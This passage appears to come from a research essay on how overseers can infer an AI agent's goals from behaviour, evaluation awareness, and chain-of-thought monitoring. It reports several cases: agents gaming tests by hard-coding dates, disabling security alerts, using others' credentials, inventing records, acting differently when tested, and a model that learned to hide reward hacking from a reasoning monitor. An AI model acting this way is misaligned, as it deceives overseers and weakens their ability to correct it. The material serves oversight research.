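**Aims that change with the prompt.** Smith and colleagues observe that a language model's apparent beliefs shift easily with context, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) goes further and argues that current models take their objectives anew from the latest prompt. Sen Sharma and colleagues found a mechanism consistent with this in their coding tasks. The model seems to reread the task in the prompt repeatedly rather than carry its sub-goal forward from token to token. When they changed what a set of 250 attention heads read from the prompt, the model switched to a sub-task from a different prompt about 94 per cent of the time.

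Whether such a model has a goal depends on the version of the representation account. Sen Sharma and colleagues say that what they found doesn't qualify if having a goal means holding a single state until the action is complete. It does qualify under the philosopher Jerry Fodor's view, in which it is enough that the content is represented whenever it causes behaviour.

On the predictive account, an observer can attribute to the model either a separate goal in each context or a single goal of doing what the prompt asks. MacDermott and colleagues favour including the instruction among the goal's variables, because an agent that follows instructions may otherwise appear to have no goal. An overseer then mainly needs to know how the model's aims vary with its prompts, and a reading taken under one prompt captures only a small part of that variation.

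**Habit without a goal**

Arghal and colleagues also placed a key in some of their grids. One set of these grids had no door, so the key was useless. The agent still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its suboptimal moves were towards it. The researchers suggest the model may have learned to associate keys with progress in games.

Under the predictive account, the agent has the goal of getting keys, because assuming that it does would improve predictions of its moves. Under the representation account, it has that goal only if an internal state represents getting the key and causes the detour, and Arghal and colleagues don't report looking for such a state. Under the training account, the answer is unclear, because nobody knows whether anything in training rewarded collecting keys.

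The philosopher Jonathan Bennett suggests a stricter version of the predictive account. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, he considers an animal that seeks food in many ways, in response to different sensory inputs. Saying that the animal wants food captures what these behaviours have in common, while a description of its physiology would show nothing that they alone share. By this standard, an agent that only drifts towards nearby keys has a habit. The case for saying that it wants keys would be much stronger if it also took long detours, opened containers and traded other objects to get them.

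Two descriptions of an AI system's goal can both fit all of its observed behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues computed optimal behaviour in a small grid world and widened the target from one square to as many as four. The optimal agent headed for the nearest target squares, which fitted both the actual reward, "reach any target square", and a narrower goal, "reach the nearest ones". When they used their measure of goal-directedness to search for a utility function, it favoured the narrower goal, because fewer strategies do well at a narrow goal and success at it is stronger evidence that the agent is trying to achieve it.

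They also prove that if an agent's decisions can affect a final outcome only through an intermediate one, the agent will score at least as high for pursuing the intermediate outcome as for pursuing the final one. For the coding agents, this means that if the code can affect the user's satisfaction only through the test results, even an agent that sincerely wants to satisfy the user will look at least as intent on passing the tests. To tell the two aims apart, the developer has to create a situation in which the user's satisfaction depends on something other than the tests.

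If two descriptions of a system's goal agreed about every possible situation, not only those observed, there would be nothing left to find out on the predictive account. But the system could still represent one and not the other, and on the representation account that would be a further fact about its goal.

### What a channel could reveal under each account

On the predictive account, a system's outputs and actions across all possible situations would determine its goal, though different descriptions of that goal could make the same predictions. No overseer has such a complete record, so a test can only show which goal on a stated list best predicts the system's behaviour in the situations tried. The chain of thought and activations can provide evidence about how the system would behave in other situations, but they don't define its goal.

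On the representation account, even an unlimited record of behaviour can't specify a system's goal, because systems with different internal states can act alike. Activations could specify it if researchers knew which states count as goals and how to interpret them in that particular system. An overseer could then learn what the system is pursuing in its current context. The system could also report such a state in its chain of thought, but the report would only be evidence of the state.

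If an AI system's goal is defined by its training, all three channels give only indirect evidence of what the training records contain, and a developer who has those records doesn't need a monitor to learn the goal. But even complete records may not show whether the agent will write working code when no test checks that it works.

The developer wants to know what the agent would do in untried situations, so the predictive account of goals fits best, with goals distinguished only as finely as the decision requires. Internal states matter to the developer mainly because they may help predict behaviour where test results do not.

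## What outputs and actions show about goals

To predict what an agent will do in new situations, a developer has to extrapolate from its past behavior. One way is to infer what the agent values, then work out what an agent with those values would do. *Inverse reinforcement learning* formalizes the first step. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each situation or action. Training then searches for a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible. In the inverse problem, an observer knows the policy and tries to recover the reward function.

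### Many rewards fit one policy

Infinitely many reward functions usually make the same policy optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate the harmless reasons for this from the serious one. An agent that values four states at 1, 2, 3 and 4 will behave exactly as if it valued them at 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, just as a shopper's choices don't depend on whether prices are in dollars or cents. A reward function that gives every state the same value also fits any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. Amin and Singh call these harmless ambiguities *representational* and accept that no experiment removes them.

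The serious kind is *experimental* ambiguity. In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square *x*. Perhaps only *x* is rewarding, or perhaps another square, *y*, is worth a little too, and the agent passes through it whenever it lies on a shortest path to *x*. Both explanations fit every move. An observer who can rearrange the walls can tell them apart. In one new maze, the agent's route shows that *y* has some value, and in another, the agent goes to *y* instead of *x* when *x* is at least eleven steps away and *y* is at most four.

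A coding agent that aims to write correct code and one that aims only to pass the tests can produce the same results on tests they can see. A developer can help tell them apart by holding back some tests, which code written only to pass the visible ones is more likely to fail.

If the observer could build any environment at all, remarkably few experiments would be enough. Amin and Singh's procedure has two stages:

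1. The observer gives the agent choices between pairs of states. One experiment can contain many such choices, so each experiment halves the number of candidates for the most valuable state. With 1,000 states, ten experiments find the best one and ten more find the worst.
2. For every other state, the observer offers a choice between keeping that state for certain and a gamble, which leads to the worst state with probability *α* and to the best with probability 1 − *α*. If the agent is indifferent at *α* = ⅔, the state is worth ⅓ on a scale where the worst is 0 and the best is 1. Each choice halves the range in which the value can lie, so ten rounds narrow every state's value to about a thousandth of the scale.

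Amin and Singh say it is unrealistic to expect an observer to have this much control over the environment. They simulated an observer who could only build walls in a ten-by-ten maze. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Even the best result from a single maze got the value of at least one square wrong by more than 5 on average. For observers with limited choices, they prove that always picking the environment guaranteed to rule out the most reward functions takes only slightly more experiments than the best possible strategy.

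Some ambiguity remains in every environment if rewards attach to moves between states rather than to the states themselves. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, who study what inverse reinforcement learning can't recover, include *potential shaping* in this category. Potential shaping takes any function Φ that gives each state a number, and adds γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′, where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts later rewards. Along any path the additions cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, so the agent still ranks all paths from that state in the same order. This doesn't affect predictions of what the agent will do, but it means that an observer can't infer the agent's aim from the reward for a single step. For example, an agent rewarded for each passing test might value passing tests for its own sake, or that reward might only be part of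 the reward for working code, given early.

### When the agent may be bad at getting what it wants

Amin and Singh assume that the agent is optimal, so everything it does shows what it values. Real agents make mistakes, and an observer who allows for them has to infer the agent's competence as well as its goal. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how much harder this makes it to infer the goal. The paper is about machines that learn human preferences by watching people, but the mathematics applies to any agent.

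One way to model an agent is to split it into a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and biases. An observer who knows the agent's policy π has to find a pair (*p*, *R*) for which *p*(*R*) = π.

Suppose a coding agent special-cases the two dates that appear in the tests. It may be aiming to pass the tests and planning well, or it may be aiming for working code and planning badly, taking two correct dates as proof that the fault is gone. Either would produce the same edits. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, a page from December 2026, describes a similar real case, in which an agent disabled security alerts after its user told it not to send Slack messages. OpenAI explains that the agent took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications, but the action alone is equally consistent with a goal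 of reducing monitoring.

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects them. The proof is one line: choose the planner that produces this policy whatever the reward. So even complete knowledge of the policy rules out no reward function. They then construct three explanations that fit any policy π:

| Explanation | Reward function | Planner |
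|---|---|---|
| Rational | *R*: 1 for the action that π takes in each state, 0 for any other | picks the action with the highest reward |
| Anti-rational | −*R*: −1 for the action that π takes, 0 for any other | picks the action with the lowest reward |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | follows π regardless of reward |

According to these explanations, the coding agent either wants exactly the edits it makes, wants to avoid them but always does what it least wants, or wants nothing and acts by rote. None of these is what people mean by the agent's goal. The second explanation reverses both the agent's goal and its competence, so it predicts the same edits as the first. A similar confusion of signs is why MacDermott and colleagues' measure gave a perfect cheese-seeking score to the mouse that always ran from the cheese.

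### Why the simplest explanation isn't the right one

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing in question. They argue that this preference doesn't help, as follows:

1. Take the simplest pair of planner and reward that fits the agent, whatever it is. Applying the planner to the reward yields the policy, and takes only a short extra instruction.
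2. A few more lines turn the policy into any of the three explanations in the table. For example, the program can define a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does.
3. Each of the three is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits.

Reversing a goal also adds little complexity. A program that describes *p* and *R* needs only two minus signs to describe −*p* and −*R*, which fit the same policy, so a preference for simplicity can't distinguish a goal from its exact opposite.

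The explanation people would find reasonable is probably longer than each of the three. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account of such a person has to include how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The explanation that the person wants whatever they do can leave out all of this detail.

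The step-by-step part of the argument holds only for programming languages whose basic operations are short, and one could invent a language in which the true explanation has the shortest code of all. The claim that reasonable explanations are complex is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples and with the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality.

A developer who knew an agent's whole policy could predict what it would do in every state without knowing which explanation of its behavior was true. The explanation would matter once the planner changed. Suppose the next version of the model plans better. An agent that wanted working code and misjudged the evidence should now repair the fault properly, while an agent that wanted passing tests may find subtler ways to game them. Although both explanations fit the same record, they can also disagree about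 any situation the record leaves out, which for a real agent is nearly all of them.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to bring in assumptions that observation can't supply. They call these *normative assumptions* because they include a view about what counts as roughly rational behaviour. For the coding agent, one such assumption could be that a skill shown in one context is available in others. The developer could show the agent someone else's code with the same two special cases and ask whether it's correct. If the agent spots the problem at once, incompetence becomes a poor explanation for its own edits. This inference seems sensible, but it would fail for a model whose abilities depend heavily on the wording of the request.

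### Agents that respond to being tested

The observer in the maze also assumes that the agent has the same reward function in every maze. Rearranging the walls doesn't help the observer if the agent notices the changes being made and behaves differently as a result. A model shows *evaluation awareness* when its behaviour depends on signs that it is being tested.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) defines an agent as evaluation-aware if its choice of action depends on a signal *Z* that carries some information about the evaluation *E*. This requires *I*(*Z*; *E*) > 0, where *I* is *mutual information*, which is zero only when knowing *Z* reveals nothing about *E*. The signal might be a typical feature of test prompts or an unnaturally tidy set of files.

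The theorem concerns *alignment hypotheses*, each of which lays down how an agent behaves in every possible interaction. It says that good behaviour under test doesn't identify the true hypothesis, only a class of hypotheses that all predict the same test results. It assumes that:

- the evaluation covers a finite set of interactions;
- the evaluator sees only behaviour;
- the agent's behaviour can depend on signs of testing;
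- the range of possible policies is wide enough to include ones that comply under test and differ elsewhere.

These assumptions don't rule out an agent like Z in the four-agent table, which acts like W whenever an interaction looks like a test and acts differently otherwise.

Even without evaluation awareness, a finite evaluation can miss a difference between Z and W, because they could differ on some arbitrary set of untested inputs. Awareness makes the difference much harder to find, because running more tests that the agent can recognise doesn't help. The evaluator has to remove the signs that reveal a test. A weak signal also meets the definition of awareness, but it does little to help the agent hide the difference, because an agent that relied on it would mistake some tests for real use and show the difference there.

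The agent may behave differently under evaluation without scheming. Santos-Grueiro distinguishes *strategic* dependence, where the agent uses the signal to pursue different objectives in different contexts, from *fragility*, where it has only learned quirks of the test material. The two look the same within the evaluation. He also fine-tuned a small language model to comply when its prompt openly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when the prompt only implied one. This shows that such a policy is possible, but not that it's common. Testing is still useful under the theorem, because a test can expose bad behaviour and bounds behaviour within the range it covers.

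### How often models write that they suspect a test

On 3 November 2026, OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published a study comparing six models on a safety test about respecting warnings with the same models in comparable situations from anonymised Codex logs. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being evaluated in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test attempts, depending on the model, and in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of cases in real use. Each model therefore wrote this somewhere between 2.4 and 18 times as often in the test as in real use.

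All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. People usually fear the opposite, that a model will behave better when it knows someone is watching.

The likely reason is that the models often misjudged what the test was for. They succeeded in 46.1 per cent of attempts overall. The rate was 61.3 per cent when they correctly worked out that the test was about respecting warnings, but 22.8 per cent when they thought it was about resisting *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Presumably a model looking for planted instructions treats a genuine warning as one. Such a failure reflects what the model believes examiners want more than how much it respects warnings.

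According to Infobae, Hsu and Arnesen caution that the test cases only approximately match the real ones, and that six models are too few for broad conclusions. The link between the model's guesses and its success rate is also only a correlation. Attempts in which the model guessed wrongly may have contained more confusing warnings, which alone could have lowered the success rate. Exame (2026) notes that the figures measure suspicion expressed in text and don't prove that any model deliberately hid what it was doing.

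### What a test score is still worth

A developer can't use a score from this test to estimate behaviour in real use. If a new model scored 50 per cent and its gap fell within the range of the first six, it would respect warnings in between 60 and 87 per cent of real cases. But its gap might fall outside that range, or even have the opposite sign. A model that correctly guessed the purpose of every test might behave better in tests than in use. OpenAI warns that evaluation awareness can lead to overestimates or underestimates of misbehaviour.

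The test was more reliable for ranking models than for predicting how well each would do in real use. Models that scored higher still tended to do better. The test can therefore give a developer some help in choosing between two models, even when its scores for both are badly wrong.

Testing can also catch an agent that behaves well when it suspects an evaluation, as long as it doesn't suspect every one. Suppose an agent misbehaves only when it doesn't suspect an evaluation, and suspects one in 83.7 per cent of attempts, the highest rate in the study. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it suspects all of twenty is 0.837²⁰, or about 3 per cent, so the developer would probably see it misbehave at least once. This calculation assumes that the agent writes down its suspicion whenever it has one, but research on activations suggests that a model can register that it is being tested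 without writing so. The attempts also aren't independent if something in the environment gives every one away. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic, in its 2026 Risk Report, takes seriously the possibility that models recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe, which would weaken behavioural tests as evidence of alignment.

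Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo said it could not properly assess the model's alignment, citing the model's strong awareness that it was being evaluated.

One remedy is to make tests out of real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by researchers at OpenAI, describes giving a new model the opening of a real conversation and letting it continue. Models showed signs of evaluation awareness about as often in these simulations as in actual use, and much more often in traditional tests. In a study of GPT-5.4, the method also predicted whether kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common with the release. It was right 92 per cent of the time for those whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A baseline built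 from deliberately difficult prompts was right 54 per cent of the time, according to a summary of the work.

Agents are harder to simulate because their behaviour depends on files, networks and the results of earlier commands. OpenAI uses another model to generate the responses of the agent's tools, and acknowledges that inconsistencies in those responses can reveal that the environment is artificial. Each generation of models is better at spotting such inconsistencies, so a test that was realistic enough for one generation may not be for the next.

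Watching live use avoids the artificial clues found in tests, but rare failures may take a long time to appear, and a monitor may miss them when they do. Safeguards also block some actions before they finish, so the developer learns less about how the agent would act without those safeguards.

### Asking the agent

A developer could also ask the agent what it was trying to do, though its answer is an output like any other. An admission that it special-cased the dates to get past the tests would be strong evidence, since an agent that sincerely wanted working code would have little reason to write that. A denial would be much weaker evidence, because an agent with either goal might write one.

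Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that a large class of training methods can't guarantee that such answers are reliable. They study how to train an AI to report what it believes about *latent* facts, which are facts that its developers can't observe.

In one example, an AI receives weather reports with measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and answers questions about the weather. Developers can reward it for correct answers about anything they can check. But nobody measured sunshine, so feedback on an answer about sunshine can depend only on what the developers do observe, not on whether the sun was actually shining.

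Two very different agents could do equally well in this training. One gives its own best guess about the weather, while the other gives the answer it predicts its evaluators would rate as true. As long as the evaluators are right, the two give the same answers and receive the same reward. Their answers differ when the evaluators are wrong and the agents can tell. Suppose the measurements from a cloudy day would convince any human that it had been sunny, but both agents have learned to recognise that such measurements mean cloud. The first agent would answer "cloudy" and the second "sunny".

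According to the theorem, no training method that relies on feedback and depends only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce the honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct. The theorem assumes that the agents are *robustly capable*, meaning that they act optimally under every change in their environment, and that the training method does not favour one agent over another that is equally capable in this sense. It also assumes that agents have beliefs in the form of a causal model of the world, which is debatable for language models.

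The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it doesn't give the probability that training will produce an agent that predicts its evaluators. A method that usually produced an honest agent would be consistent with it. Friedl and colleagues even show that correct feedback can give an agent an incentive to answer honestly under some circumstances. The theorem also covers only methods that depend on behaviour alone, so it wouldn't apply to a method that also looked inside the agent.

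Friedl and colleagues deal with questions about the agent's environment, but the difficulty seems at least as great for questions about its goals. Developers can check many answers about the weather but never observe a goal directly. If they reward the agent for describing its goals to match their own reading of its behaviour, it may learn to tell them what they would have concluded anyway. Its report would then be least informative when they have misread its behaviour.

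### Why behaviour persuades

Despite these limits, overseers may still need behavioural evidence to persuade others to act on misalignment. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, makes this argument in *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* (2025). Discovering that a model is misaligned does little good unless somebody acts on it, for example by withdrawing the model. The people who have to be convinced may include executives who would lose money and officials with no experience of studying model internals. Greenblatt doubts that evidence from a model's internals would persuade them if nobody could point to anything the model had done.

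One advantage of evidence from actions is that outsiders can check it. To accept a claim based on a probe, they have to trust that the probe measures what its makers believe it measures. A claim based on an action comes with a log, a changed file or an email that anyone can inspect, and they don't need a theory of neural networks to see a problem in it. OpenAI now uses AI agents as auditors, which alter a task, watch what a model does and adapt their next attempt, much as Amin and Singh's observer chooses each maze based on what happened in the last one. These auditors have found models using other people's credentials to complete tasks, and making up replacement records without telling the user.

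Armstrong and Mindermann's result suggests another reason such findings persuade people. Behaviour alone never implies a goal, yet people agree fairly well about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what reasonable planning looks like. Jurors who hear about borrowed credentials and invented records therefore infer a motive in roughly the same way and reach roughly the same verdict.

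But people formed those shared assumptions by living with other people, and they may not suit AI systems. An employee who switched off the security alerts after a request for fewer Slack messages would have trouble convincing anyone that it was a misunderstanding, but a language model may well have misunderstood the request. Evidence that is easy to understand can therefore mislead people, and an auditor who finds a damning action still has to vary the situation to see whether the agent repeats it when the innocent explanation no longer applies. In the Slack case, the auditor could tell the agent explicitly that monitoring notifications must stay on, then check whether it leaves them on.

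Evidence from actions can be easy to interpret but hard to find. An agent that behaves well whenever it is observed leaves no incriminating log, whatever its goals. Other channels could still help, even if they aren't convincing on their own. A suspicious remark in the chain of thought or a flag from a probe can help an auditor choose which situations to test. If the agent then misbehaves, the auditor can use that action as evidence to convince others.

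## What written reasoning adds

A coding agent usually writes some reasoning before it edits a file, and two agents that make the same edits may write different reasoning. One may trace a failure to the date handling but misjudge the repair, while the other notes that the test only checks two dates. A monitor that reads this reasoning can sometimes distinguish between agents whose actions match. How much it should trust the reasoning depends partly on whether the model needed to write it to reach its answer.

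### Why models write out their working

A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers. Later tokens can draw on what the network computed for earlier ones, but a result from the last layer can return to the first only if the model outputs it as a token and reads it back. This limits how many steps a model can take without writing anything down when each step needs the result of the one before.

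If a model can take ten dependent steps in one pass, and finding a fault means following a value through forty function calls, the model has to write down at least three intermediate results. A monitor that reads them sees part of the calculation, even if none of it appears in the one-line correction that follows.

Investigators relied on this extra information after OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026. Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack. Ryan Greenblatt, who led Redwood's part, wrote that the work would have been much harder without the chains of thought, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana* (2026). Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that overseers can search such text for an intent to misbehave, though they accept that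 some misbehaviour will go unnoticed.

The argument from layers has two gaps. First, it shows that a model must write something during a long calculation, but the model could in principle hide its intermediate results in innocent-looking text, a practice known as steganography. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that current models have little ability to do this. Second, the argument doesn't cover anything a model can work out in a single pass. A model probably has to write a good deal to plan a long intrusion into a company's network, but it may decide to special-case two dates without writing anything.

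### Reasoning that only accompanies an answer

When a model could have answered without writing out its reasoning, that reasoning may be a *rationalisation*, a plausible justification for an answer the model would have given anyway. Li and colleagues credit the distinction between chain of thought as computation and as rationalisation to Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, who found in 2025 that models struggle to evade monitors on tasks that require written reasoning.

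Reasoning that a model relies on can read the same as reasoning it doesn't, so researchers have to alter the text to tell them apart. They can cut a chain of thought off halfway, or insert a mistake, and see whether the answer changes. Suppose a coding agent writes a page about leap years and then corrects a condition. If it makes the same correction after researchers delete the page, it didn't need that reasoning to make the correction.

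Neither result is conclusive. An agent that makes the same correction after half of its written reasoning is removed may have had enough information in the remaining half, or may have redone the missing steps internally. A changed answer shows that the model uses the text, but not that the words mean the same thing to the model as to a human reader.

### Hints that models use without mentioning

Researchers can also introduce a known influence and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (April 2025) by adding hints about the answer to questions. In cases where the model used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned it 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent. A monitor that searched for such mentions would therefore have missed three quarters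 of the cases with Claude.

Li and colleagues asked DeepSeek-14B what a passage by Pope Urban II about Jerusalem illustrated, and it correctly chose pilgrimages to religious centres. When the prompt added that a Stanford professor favoured "the reconstruction of trade routes", the model switched to that answer. It did not switch when the prompt presented the same wrong answer as the user's own belief, so the appeal to authority seems to have mattered.

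Zaman and Srivastava replied in 2026 that an unmentioned hint can still shape the written steps. A model that has read the professor's opinion might start with trade routes, recall facts about medieval commerce, and never consider pilgrimages. If those steps lead it to the wrong answer, the text was part of the computation and not a mere rationalisation.

This is a fair objection to treating every unmentioned hint as unfaithful reasoning. But it is less reassuring for an overseer, who could read every step that led to the trade routes and still not learn why the model reasoned in that direction. An aim could steer reasoning in the same way. A coding agent that aims to pass the tests might look at the test file before the specification and write a sensible remark at every step without stating that aim.

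Li and colleagues found that DeepSeek-14B acknowledged hints much more often, mentioning the expert's endorsement in 73 per cent of a small, selected set of cases. This isn't evidence of progress since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because the model, the hints and the selection of cases all differ. They also tested the hints on QwQ-32B, another open-weight model, but only to see whether the hints swayed its answers. Even when a model mentions a hint, it may not accurately describe how the hint affected its answer. For example, it could write that it will set the professor's opinion aside, then choose the professor's answer because of the endorsement.

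Hints are a hard test for chain-of-thought monitoring because a model can follow a hint without writing out any reasoning. The mention rates are therefore weak evidence about calculations that a model can't do without writing out the steps. They're more relevant to aims, which may also influence an answer without any written reasoning.

### What even a faithful trace leaves out

Even if everything a coding agent writes accurately reflects how it reached its edits, the text can still omit the agent's aim, because many tasks give the agent no reason to think about it. Similarly, someone driving to work thinks about the traffic and may never think about why they want to get there.

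If a program wrongly rejects 29 February, an agent that wants working code and an agent that wants to pass the tests may both write "the leap-year condition is wrong, correct it". Correcting the condition is the easiest way to achieve either aim, so neither agent has to deliberate. The agents' aims are more likely to show in the text when they require different actions. A developer could include a faulty test that correct code will fail, then read what the agent writes when it discovers the fault.

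A faithful trace also covers only the run that produced it. Suppose an agent would use a colleague's password if it lacked permission to finish its work. On a run where it has all the permissions it needs, it performs no computation about passwords, so a faithful trace won't mention them. On the predictive account of goals, even a faithful trace of one run therefore can't specify the agent's goal. Traces from many varied tasks would be better evidence, though they still wouldn't cover every situation.

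Incriminating text in a trace is much stronger evidence of a bad aim than its absence is of a good one. Suppose agents aiming only to pass the tests write this down in 25 per cent of their traces, the rate at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet admitted to using hints, and other agents write something similar in 0.5 per cent. If an agent is initially as likely to have one aim as the other, finding such a statement in a trace raises the probability that it aims only to pass from 50 to 98 per cent, while not finding one lowers it only to 43 per cent. As with repeated clean tests, a hundred more traces without such a statement would add nothing if the agent belongs to a type that never writes its aim down.

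### Faithfulness and monitorability come apart

*Monitorability* is the degree to which a particular monitor can detect a particular property from the information available to it, so unlike faithfulness, it depends on the monitor. The two case studies by Li and colleagues give reason not to treat progress on one as progress on the other.

In the security study, classifiers that read only the text did as well as the probes on DeepSeek-14B's activations, so Li and colleagues looked for causal evidence. They held the model's activations at their average value along the direction that the probe used to detect "identifies a vulnerability". This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while doing the same with each of five random directions changed between 5 and 11 verdicts. The intervention also removed the identification step from 13 of the 27 analyses that had contained it.

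This suggests that the internal state behind the written step influences the answer, as faithfulness requires, although the effect is only slightly larger than that of the random directions (*p* = 0.051 for the verdicts). It does not show that the whole analysis was faithful.

The jury seems to have failed through poor judgment. It did worse than always answering "correct", even though it had the reference answer. Across three models, it labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect and often upgraded the rest to "partially correct". Li and colleagues then told it to quote code as evidence for every condition that a vulnerability needed. It then accepted almost no analysis as correct, so the instruction had replaced a lenient bias with a strict one. Longer or more honest traces would probably not have helped, because the jury couldn't judge the ones it had.

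In the hint study the monitor succeeded, but Li and colleagues could not find where in the model the hint took effect. They used *activation patching*, which copies activations from a run without the hint into a run with it. Each time they measured how far the model's preference for the correct answer recovered:

*R* = (*m*(patched) − *m*(hinted)) / (*m*(clean) − *m*(hinted))

Here *m* is the margin by which the model scores the correct answer above the hinted one. If the margin is 4 without the hint, −2 with it and 1 after patching, *R* is 0.5, meaning the patch has undone half of the hint's effect. A compact mechanism for the hint would be a place where patching restores much more in swayed cases than in unswayed ones. An initial scan seemed to find such places, but the effect disappeared when Li and colleagues patched them and when they tested on new cases. Seven tests in total revealed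 no compact mechanism.

The hint's influence may be spread widely through the network, or these methods may be too weak to find it. Either way, a perfect monitor score doesn't establish that the traces are faithful. If researchers could switch the hint's influence on and off inside the model, they could check whether the written mentions of the hint changed with it.

Li and colleagues propose that anyone making a claim about chain-of-thought oversight list each link the claim depends on and mark it as supported, unsupported or assumed. By this standard, a university that used DeepSeek-14B as a tutor could use the monitor to flag swayed answers in similar cases, but could not present the model's trace to students as an account of how the model reached its answer.

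Both studies are small, and their monitors are no longer the best available. Li and colleagues expect newer models such as GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 to do better. But once a monitor judges security flaws more accurately than people do, people can no longer verify its judgments by comparing them with their own, and someone would have to run the supposed exploit instead.

Developers don't yet publish enough for outsiders to check both properties. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers report two measures of the text's quality (naturalness and faithfulness) and two of the monitor's effectiveness (its detection rate and *uplift*, meaning how much the text improves detection). An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none discloses all four.

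### Missing information, misreading and misjudgment

Anwar and colleagues give a mathematical account of the difference between information that isn't in the text and information that the monitor fails to use. Their model has four parts: a prompt *X*, a chain of thought *Z*, an output *O*, and the attribute *Y* that the monitor is looking for, such as whether the code games the tests. They define uplift, δ, as the accuracy of an ideal monitor that reads the prompt and the chain of thought, minus the accuracy of an ideal monitor that reads only the prompt. They prove that

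0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*))

where *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*) is the information that the chain of thought carries about the attribute beyond what the prompt already gives. If that is zero, no monitor can gain anything from the text, however capable it is.

Suppose a coding agent games the tests on half of its runs, writes about it in 60 per cent of those, and never writes about it on honest runs. A monitor that sees only the prompt can be at most 50 per cent accurate. In every hundred runs, an ideal monitor that also sees the text catches 30 of the 50 gamed runs and passes all 50 honest ones, so its accuracy is 80 per cent and the uplift is 0.3. The formula gives a ceiling of about 0.74, so it doesn't predict the uplift well, though it can rule out a large uplift when the text carries little information.

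Text can be closely tied to the output and still be useless to the monitor. An agent's reasoning might let a reader predict every variable name in the code but not whether the code recognises the test inputs. Anwar and colleagues conclude that a link between the text and the output is necessary but not sufficient for uplift. This also qualifies the argument from layers, since a model that has to write out its working may still not write the part the overseer wants.

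When the information is there, an actual monitor can lose it in two ways:

- The *information gap* measures how badly the monitor predicts the output from the text. A monitor with a large gap reads "use the short path for known dates" and doesn't realise that the code will contain two hard-coded answers.
- The *elicitation error* measures how badly the monitor judges the attribute once it knows the output. Such a monitor expects the two hard-coded answers but doesn't count them as gaming.

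The two errors add up to an upper bound on the monitor's total error, ε, and the monitor's accuracy falls short of the ideal by at most √(2ε). Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to dominate for current models, because they have little ability to write in coded language. The security study is consistent with this expectation, since its jury was given the output and still misjudged it.

Distinguishing the information gap from elicitation error is useful because they have different remedies. A developer can reduce the information gap by choosing a monitor that resembles the monitored model, and can reduce elicitation error by giving the monitor more capacity or computing time. A model that monitors itself has no information gap, which would explain an earlier finding that a model trained to write in code is its own best monitor. That doesn't make it trustworthy, since any unwillingness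 to report on itself would count as elicitation error.

Uplift is measured in accuracy, so it can miss useful evidence of rare behaviour. In the earlier example, an alarm raised the probability of gaming from 1 to 14 per cent, but the most accurate verdict was still "honest" for every run, so a trace that supplied the same evidence would have an uplift of zero.

The framework also assumes that the prompt and the output determine the attribute. This is reasonable for questions such as whether code games its tests. It implies that an ideal reader of the code would learn nothing more about the attribute from the reasoning, which helps only because real monitors find code hard to judge or because it is available before the agent acts. But no single output determines an agent's goal, so the reasoning could add information even for an ideal monitor, as it did in the four-agent table, where only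 the chain of thought revealed agent X's goal.

### Training can hide reasoning or draw it out

Penalising suspicious reasoning during training, which a developer might do to improve behaviour, can instead teach a model to hide its cheating. Anwar and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on difficult maths problems, using a deliberately flawed scoring system that gave any negative answer as much credit as the correct one. A monitor read the chain of thought for signs of cheating, and the model received more reward if the monitor found none. The model learned to write working that looked genuine and then give an answer that exploited the flaw. In other experiments, the reasoning became less revealing even when training did not score the text.

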